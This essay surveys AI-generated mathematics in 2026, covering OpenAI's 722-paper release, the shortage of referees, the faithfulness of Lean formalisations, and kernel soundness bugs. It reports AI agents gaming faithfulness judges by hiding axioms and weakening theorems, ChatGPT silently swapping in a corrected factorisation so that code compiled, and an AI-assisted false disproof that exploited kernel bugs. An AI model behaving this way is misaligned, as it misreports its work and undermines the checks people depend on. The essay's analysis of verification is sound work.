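Hales and Mochizuki each presented their colleagues with one enormous proof, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI presented mathematicians with hundreds. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the October results at 377, and some reports give 719 papers, the number left after the three withdrawals. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had mentioned more than 100 solved problems.

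*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can sometimes check directly. Most of the others are general proofs, and some are long. One 199-page proof establishes a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open question about prime numbers.

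About 42% of the papers came with a proof of the main result in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet established whether the Lean statements match the problems they are supposed to settle. The more than 400 papers without a Lean proof of the main result were left for people to read.

The first withdrawals came within 24 hours, when OpenAI withdrew three papers because it had found a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and a complete Lean proof of the same argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

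By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for research at this level. Seventeen papers out of 722 is 2.4%, a low rate for new mathematics, but it counts only the errors found in four days, when hardly anyone had read the papers closely.

The withdrawals also show how errors spread between papers. The release's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a question about which equations an algorithm can decide, is 62 pages long and depends on two other new papers from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 73%. Usually, years pass before other people build on a result, and some mistakes surface when they try to use it. Here, the model built on its own results before anyone outside the company could look at them.

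The published results are also subject to a selection effect. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so more than 3,600 attempts produced nothing that the company chose to publish. If its screening let through one in 100 failed attempts, about 37 of the 372 published results would be wrong, nearly all of them among those without a Lean proof. The true rate may be much lower, but outsiders can't tell, because it depends on how OpenAI screened the proofs that it did not formalise.

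In February 2026, OpenAI ran an earlier model on ten research-level problems set by specialists. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

### How mathematicians responded

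Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed responses from mathematicians in the first days. Many were astonished. Tim Santens had thought of the weaker Riemann result as science fiction. Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory section and saw almost every major open problem in the field.

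Others were angry, or worried about what comes next. Henry Wilton, who cares about at least 13 of the problems, expects that checking and digesting those proofs will take months. He noticed at a glance that the quality of the writing varied wildly. He also objects that the papers name no authors, that OpenAI has not submitted them to journals, and that it withheld its failure rate. The last complaint seems only partly fair, because OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried. But Leech and colleagues note that it released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

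The best account of reading one of these papers comes from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent many years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than current methods do. OpenAI's release contained a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent on the first evening. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining why that work could be applied despite known impossibility results, which is the first thing a referee wants to know. To find out what a central component was meant to do, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced together an answer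 from claims scattered across the paper.

That paper does have a Lean proof, and Aaronson is fairly sure the result is right, even though he wrote the next day that hardly any human had understood any of the 372. Such confidence without understanding is new, because referees used to judge a proof by trying to understand it. If a paper has a good Lean proof, people can now put off understanding it without doubting the theorem. If a paper has no such proof and is badly written, nobody knows whether the theorem is true. Bad writing also lowers the catch rate, because a reader who can't follow the argument can't see where it goes wrong.

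The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson calls it untenable to say that nobody should solve open problems with AI, since anyone has always been free to try them, and he is surely right. Wilton's complaint is harder to dismiss, because it concerns who has to do the checking. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a Verge report based on responses from more than three dozen mathematicians, says the burden is "landing on everyone else".

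### Cheap drafts and scarce readers

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. This estimate is too low if it leaves out the failed attempts. If all 4,000 attempts had each cost as much as a success, the cost per published result would be nearly eleven times as high, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a research mathematician's salary.

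Suppose a specialist needs two weeks to check one result, which is optimistic for a long paper. Checking all 372 would take about 14 years of full-time work. At three hours each, the computing behind them takes 46 days on a single machine, and a company can spread it over as many machines as it likes. It can't spread the checking the same way, because perhaps only a few dozen people can referee a given paper, all of them have other work, and training another takes about a decade.

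Economists have described the same imbalance in business. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports on a model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce while the human capacity to check it stays scarce. They add that people learn to judge work by doing it as beginners, and AI is taking over beginners' tasks, so the supply of competent checkers may shrink as demand for them grows. Henry Bradford raised the same worry in *Proofs and Prompts*, where he suggested that young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good at mathematics. The evidence so far is thin. Murray cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, but that is a weak basis for predicting whether there will be enough referees in 2040.

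Theoretical computer science has already had to change its rules. STOC, one of its leading conferences, had used double-blind reviewing, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and its 2026 announcement still told authors to leave their names off their papers. STOC's *Experimental Program* describes an AI tool, based on Google's Gemini, that the conference tried out that year to look for technical mistakes in papers before authors submitted them.

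The organisers went much further for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

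The video rule is the most interesting, because it moves some of the work of screening from reviewers to authors. Explaining a proof on camera takes an afternoon for someone who understands it, but is difficult for someone who has only prompted a model. The rule should therefore raise the share of submissions worth a referee's time. It doesn't help referees catch errors, since people can understand a wrong proof and explain it with conviction. Public lists may help more with that, because they let anyone who spots a mistake report it before the committee decides, and they put the authors' reputations at stake.

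The cap does little to limit submissions, because few authors ever sent five papers to one conference and a limit per author does not limit the number of authors. The two previous editions had drawn about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

### Checking a proof with a few random probes

Reading a random sample of a long proof does not solve the shortage of readers. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a referee who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of picking it. Sampling can work if someone first rewrites the proof in a special form, called a *probabilistically checkable proof*. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a verifier can check a proof of any length in this form by looking at a handful of randomly chosen places.

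The generator can rewrite the proof so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. One way is to turn the lines of the proof into numbers and find a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 2x + 5, that takes those numbers as its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator then writes down the polynomial's values at many more points, working with remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers small. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d points. So if the generator writes down 100d values, the encodings of two different proofs will differ in at least 99% of places, even if the proofs differ in only one line.

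The rule that every line must follow from earlier ones also becomes an equation between polynomials, with the help of extra values that the generator supplies. The equation holds at every point if all the lines are right, but fails at nearly every point if even one is wrong. The verifier picks a point at random, reads the few values that the equation involves, and checks whether it holds there. A dishonest generator might write down numbers that don't come from any polynomial, so the verifier also tests for that by sampling.

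Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved the strongest form of this in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* (1992), building on work by Arora and Safra. Their theorem covers every question in NP, including whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof within the given length, anything the generator writes will fail at least half the time. Twenty independent rounds cut the chance of a false acceptance to less than one in a million.

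That guarantee is far better than any available for software tests or human referees, whose false acceptance rates rise when a generator learns what they miss. It caps the false acceptance rate for any generator, even an adversarial one, as long as the generator has to fix the encoded proof before the verifier chooses which parts to check.

None of this helps with a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. The encoding starts from a complete formal proof, with every step written out according to exact rules, so it can't represent steps that the prose skips with "it is easy to see that". Someone has to fill in those steps first, and referees don't have time to do that. Once a complete formal proof exists, an ordinary program can read all of it in time roughly proportional to its length. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released 17 million lines of Lean as a proof of the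 Riemann hypothesis, instead of a prose explanation that had run to more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine reported that experts expected to have checked the code within hours. Random probes would have saved some of that computing time, but they are more useful when the verifier is a much weaker machine than the generator or cannot store the whole proof.

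## Whether a formal statement says what was claimed

A computer can check millions of lines of Lean in hours, but the check doesn't cover the prose that the code was translated from. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, cites David Hilbert's roughly century-old definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either a logical axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written this way. Mathematicians write their proofs in prose, so someone has to translate a proof into Lean before a computer can check it. When an AI system does the translating, this is called autoformalisation.

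Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add hb`

Everything before the `:=` is the statement that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. Everything after it is the proof, which here just cites a fact from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, confirms that the proof establishes the statement.

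A translator has to write a statement that means the same as the English theorem, and then prove it. Lean checks only the proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The gap between claim and artefact therefore remains even in formal mathematics, the field with the best tools for checking proofs.

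### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard deliberately mistranslates it in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean. Buzzard's version reads: for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right and compiles in Lean, but it is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

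Lean compiles the statement because a false statement can still be well-formed, but Lean will not accept a proof of one unless the kernel has a bug. Anyone who tried to prove this version would get stuck and look for the reason. Mistranslations that make a theorem too strong tend to be discovered this way.

Proof checking does not reveal a formalization error that makes a theorem too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard result, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point. The second omits this condition and is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. The third lets the maximum point x depend on the point y it is compared with, so it requires only that for every y in the set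 there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, since x can be y itself. Lean will accept a one-line proof of the third version under the name of the real theorem.

Library conventions can make a translation wrong in subtler ways. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate into Lean the statement that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib's inverse function has to return something for every matrix, so it returns the zero matrix for those. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies the conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

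### Statements that take thousands of lines

The length of a proof has little to do with how hard its statement is to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a competent reader can check a correct statement of it in a minute. Checking is harder when a theorem involves objects that Mathlib does not yet define, because someone has to write the definitions, and they are part of the statement.

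The Hodge conjecture, an open problem about spaces defined by polynomial equations, is one of these. Buzzard describes a Lean version, proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, that uses more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. An error in any definition the statement uses could turn it into a different conjecture, and a later "proof of the Hodge conjecture" might prove something else.

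The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an open library that AI systems write under human direction. Tau Ceti's founders do not aim to curate it as Mathlib's do. About 5,600 of the imported lines are crucial because they contain the definitions. These include definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern and most of which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

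That evidence is good, but it rules out only errors that would make the theorem false. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the list would omit the real group, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no proof would compile. If the code instead defined a family on the list too broadly, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and a proof could compile without revealing the error. A family that included every group would make the theorem trivial. The Hodge conjecture lacks even this evidence, because nobody has a proof.

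Lean code that comes with a paper may not state the main theorem, so its presence does not show that Lean has checked the main result. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its headline Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but which is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard knows of no reason to expect the remaining statements to fail inspection, but in mid-November many of them had not yet been inspected.

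### A true theorem with a wrong proof

If the formal statement is a faithful translation and Lean accepts the proof, then the theorem is true, but the proof in the paper may still be wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with school algebra. They took the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and wrote a deliberately bad proof of it. They factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and argued that neither factor is negative, so the product isn't either. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while the polynomial gives 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof. The code it returned compiled because ChatGPT had replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying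 so. A student who submitted the bad proof and saw "accepted by Lean" would have learned that the theorem is true, but might also have wrongly concluded that their algebra was correct.

This happens because people usually have the model rewrite its code until Lean accepts it, without checking the code against the original argument. The model may therefore replace a correct argument with a different proof, as it did in a second example about the trace of a squared matrix. If the argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to get code that Lean accepts.

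Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of its results. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and an operation N that differentiates a function in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the result can be when one undoes N. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two texts then give

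- on paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker, since it needs control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break F into waves of frequency k. Undoing N can magnify a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Four extra derivatives of F contribute a factor of about 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so the terms in the paper's sum shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions such a sum converges whenever the power is greater than 2, so four derivatives suffice. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that makes the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires a fifth derivative. The paper's short calculation looks right, but the Lean code does not confirm it.

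A second, more fundamental mismatch is that the paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure by one measure of the velocity, while the Lean code uses a different method to prove a bound that also involves the velocity's rate of change. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues dispute only whether the Lean code matches OpenAI's written proof. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The extra derivative does not undermine the theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

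How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. Eigner and colleagues call a formal version *statement-faithful* if it establishes the same claim, with the same objects, conditions and quantities, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. A statement-faithful version of the final theorem is enough for someone who wants to know whether fluids can blow up, but not for someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper or learn the method. For those readers, a referee still has to check the written proof. Astra described each discrepancy after about three minutes' work, which is a little reassuring, although the researchers had told it which bound worried them.

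### What the undecidability argument shows

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem can never go away completely, because faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from a definition that contains a hidden trap.

Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. It picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then nₑ doesn't exist, r is undefined, and there is nothing to translate. A faithful translator therefore has to know whether nₑ exists.

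No algorithm can always tell whether some n leaves such an equation without a solution. For any computer program, one can construct an equation of this kind that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The question is then whether the program runs forever on some input. This is harder than the halting problem, because even a machine that could tell whether a program halts on any one input would have to check infinitely many inputs before concluding that the program halts on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues build definitions at every higher level of difficulty by nesting more conditions of the form "for every" and "there is".

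Lean does not catch this problem, because it substitutes a default value for the missing number. For the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has a solution (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so the number in the definition does not exist. But the usual way to write "the least number such that" in Lean returns 0 when there is no such number. So r becomes 1, the identity becomes 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, and Lean accepts a proof about a number that the textbook did not define.

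The theorem rules out a translator that gives an answer for every text and is never wrong, but it allows one that is never wrong and sometimes declines to answer. A careful person given this textbook would decline and ask the author to show that the number exists. A translator could also state the existence of nₑ as an explicit assumption in the Lean theorem, where readers would see it. Similarly, no method can determine for every program whether it halts, but for many programs it is easy to tell.

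The result therefore has no bearing on whether a particular translation is faithful. Comparing m + 4 with m + 5 is tedious but decidable. Bastounis and colleagues go too far in writing that the theorem dooms current methods to mistranslate. Those methods mistranslate because they stop as soon as Lean accepts their output, and they would still mistranslate if every question about definitions had a computable answer.

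### Twenty-six textbooks

In May 2026 a team led from Meta announced the largest translation so far. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel et al., 2026) describes a system that set thousands of AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, to work on 26 open-access textbooks for about a week each. The agents wrote about 500,000 lines of Lean. By the team's count, they formalised 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71.3%. The rate for individual books ranged from 40% for Lie groups to 98.9% for real analysis.

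Three AI judges graded whether each statement was faithful to the book, and only faithful statements counted. The judges could also query a map of which definitions each theorem depends on. The team needed the map because the agents cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code, altering the conditions of theorems, and replacing complicated objects such as manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension) with oversimplified ones, which could spoil every later statement that used them. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but the agents learned to hide it better. Rammal and colleagues report that human experts inspected the code for one example book and agreed with the judges.

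Bastounis and colleagues quote forum comments from Lean users who found problems in other books. Jack McCarthy looked at a book with a claimed success rate of 56%, which matches only *Geometry of Manifolds*, where the team counted 40 of 72 statements as successes. McCarthy could not find a statement without a fatal error and put the true rate at 0%. Brian Nugent read the algebraic geometry code and found that the results the system had proved were already in Mathlib.

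If McCarthy is right, the judges' false acceptance rate on that book was at least 40 out of 72. One bad definition of a manifold plausibly accounts for much of this, since an error there affects everything built on it. But the comments cover only two of the 26 books, and Nugent complains that little was new, not that statements were false. Bastounis and colleagues call Meta's claims refuted. That seems fair for the geometry book if McCarthy's reading holds up, but nobody has published an error rate for the whole library. Slides from Meta (2026) list working with Lean experts on checking faithfulness as one of the project's next steps.

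### Measuring and testing faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap more carefully by asking AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks, without their proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and two AI judges from different companies each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced compiling code for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers checked all the rejected translations and confirmed that most were real errors, which accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

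Much of the gap came from letting the model see Lean's error messages. In the simplest comparison, this feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The number that also passed the judges rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. The error messages helped the model make code compile but gave no information about whether the code kept the original meaning, so the search found more translations of both kinds.

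Newer models do far better on the same statements. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had about 83% of their translations accepted in a single attempt, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. When AI reviewers with access to Lean examined the 54 rejections, they classified only four as translation errors. Most of the others were mistakes by the judge. As with tests for rare diseases, if a judge's error rates stay the same, more of its rejections are false alarms when translation errors become rarer. For example, if a judge errs 10% of the time in each direction, 79% of its rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong.

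These results are encouraging for textbook material, but both models may have seen the books in training, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and nobody checked the translations that the judge accepted. The statements were also short. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found some drift in meaning in 19% of translations by a leading system. We can't infer much from either result about a statement that needs 10,000 lines of new definitions.

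Several tests can catch a bad translation without a human expert reading all of it. AI judges take the least effort to use. The two-judge rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of 59 translations from another system, about as often as the reviewers agreed with one another. A single overall score can hide one fatal flaw among many correct details, so *FaithSieve* (2026) has its judge score separate aspects of a statement, such as its objects and the direction of its implications. A translation passes only if every critical aspect clears the threshold.

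In another test, two systems translate the same sentence independently, and a program tries to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. Any two true statements imply each other, because one can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. Proving implication therefore doesn't show that two theorems mean the same thing, so the procedure that Zhang and colleagues used also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. It certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent. The other 70 might also be equivalent, since the search for proofs was limited. The test also passes two translations that misread the sentence in the same way.

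Perturbation tests change one detail and check the effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) changes a single number in the English text and checks whether the Lean code changes to match. Eigner and colleagues apply the same idea to a finished proof, changing one condition at a time and rerunning the check. If someone changes n ≥ 3 to n ≥ 2 in a correct version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof has to fail, because 3² + 4² = 5². If it still passed, the condition would have no effect. But a theorem can also stay true without a condition if the original assumed more than it needed, so a pass justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there is a mistake.

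Eigner and colleagues also have an auditor translate the Lean code back into a literal English sentence and compare it with the original. They copy out and freeze the original before any checking begins so that nobody can swap in an easier claim. Bastounis and colleagues correctly object that the translation back can be unfaithful too, but Eigner and colleagues treat it only as a warning signal. If the original sentence has two reasonable readings, their procedure checks both separately, and a person decides which one the author meant.

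Deciding whether a formal statement says what was claimed is easiest for the author, who at least knows what the theorem was supposed to mean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can use AI to verify their own papers in Lean. For theorems that come from an AI system, the next best arrangement is to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers works this way. People review each problem when someone proposes it, and the problems rely mostly on definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additional set-up, which is short enough for a reviewer to read.

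## Whether the checking program can be trusted

Even when everyone agrees on the statement, readers have to trust the program that accepts the proof. Lean's designers kept that program, the kernel, small. Most of Lean is software that helps people and AI systems write proofs by filling in obvious steps, searching libraries and expanding readable code into a fully explicit argument. A bug in that software should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks the finished argument from scratch.

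Lean treats every statement as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. In the earlier theorem about even numbers, the proof `ha.add hb` applies a library fact to `ha`, a proof that a is even, and `hb`, a proof that b is even. The result is a proof that a + b is even. The kernel checks that `ha` and `hb` have the right types and that the type of the result matches the theorem's statement. It applies the same rules to each step of a longer proof. Because the kernel does only this, it is small enough for specialists to read in full, whereas nobody could read the millions of lines it checks.

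However, one gap in the kernel can be enough to prove anything. Suppose a gap lets through proofs of both A and not-A. A implies "A or B", where B can be any statement. Not-A rules out A, so B follows. A generator that has found one contradiction can therefore "prove" any statement.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had found an exception or a proof when, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

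Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of data, including nested ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one. In some cases the conversion dropped part of the definition, and the kernel never checked that part. A malformed expression there could lead to a contradiction.

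Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression that the disproof put there. That bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the disproof had passed a week-old version without the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

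On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later. Some users also proposed blocking the method the disproof had used to bypass Lean's front end, which would have caught the malformed expression. De Moura rejects this because an attacker has other ways past the front end. He is right, since if a kernel is safe only when other software works correctly, readers have to trust that software too.

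The case shows that a second checker may add little protection against a generator that looks for bugs. If errors are accidental and independent, two checkers that each accept one bad proof in a million will both accept only one in a trillion. But someone who searches deliberately can find a hole in each checker separately and then build a proof that exploits both, so the second checker adds to the work of the search instead of multiplying it. Checkers can also share a bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design.

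In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, says that few serious kernel bugs had turned up in years of use before 2026, when powerful AI models became very good at finding them. People also began to worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being explicitly told to.

### Paulson's criticism

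In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson makes two complaints about Lean's design. Paulson created Isabelle, another proof assistant, and concedes that it has had soundness bugs too.

Paulson's first complaint is about storing proofs. Lean keeps each proof as a complete object so that other programs can check it again. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it won't start when your own car breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. In an older design, due to Robin Milner, the programming language itself ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system can discard each proof once it has checked it.

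Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can sometimes catch errors the first one misses. But the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show that nanoda has ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use.

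Paulson's other complaint is that Lean puts too much in the kernel. Lean's kernel has nested types built in, whereas Isabelle and its relatives start from a few axioms of logic and construct recursive types and functions from them, outside the kernel. This is tedious for the people who build the system, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. For anyone who cares most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have smaller logics, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light.

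I think the second complaint is stronger, and Lean's developers have partly acted on it by simplifying the kernel's logic and working on smaller kernels. But Paulson's comparison leaves out one advantage of stored proofs, which is that people can run a new and better checker on an old proof without rebuilding it.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

The developers responded mainly by proving that a kernel makes no mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean came with four additional kernels, two of them new. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision.

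The proof translates Lean's logic into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. Lean's type `False` has no objects, so it becomes the empty set. By the consistency theorem, everything con-leche accepts has such a translation. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would translate into a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The theorem covers any input, including input an adversary designed to exploit the kernel.

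At the end of July, Breitner had first asked Claude for a different checker, one that would justify every step in set theory as it ran, so that each accepted proof would come with its own guarantee. That checker handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Proving the checker correct once removes the need to justify each step during checking. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

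The theorem still rests on several assumptions, one of which is that set theory is consistent. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that translating a logic like Lean's into set theory takes the standard axioms plus a hierarchy of extremely large infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency must rely on another system, whose consistency is also assumed. Few mathematicians worry about this, since a contradiction in set theory would undermine much more than Lean.

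The reasoning is also circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof happened to contain an error that the bug would make the kernel accept. Anyone can also check the proof with the other kernels.

A more practical worry is that the software con-leche depends on could have bugs. The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version, which uses a library for arithmetic on large numbers. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

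Such bugs do occur. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 putting blue check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The error was in a low-level routine for handling text, not in the kernel's logic, and the developers fixed it in the next version.

### Seventeen million lines

The hardest test of all this machinery came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This means that the number of primes up to n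 differs by not much more than √n from what one would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe the primes that leave a given remainder on division.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used them as criteria and reported that the proof met all four.

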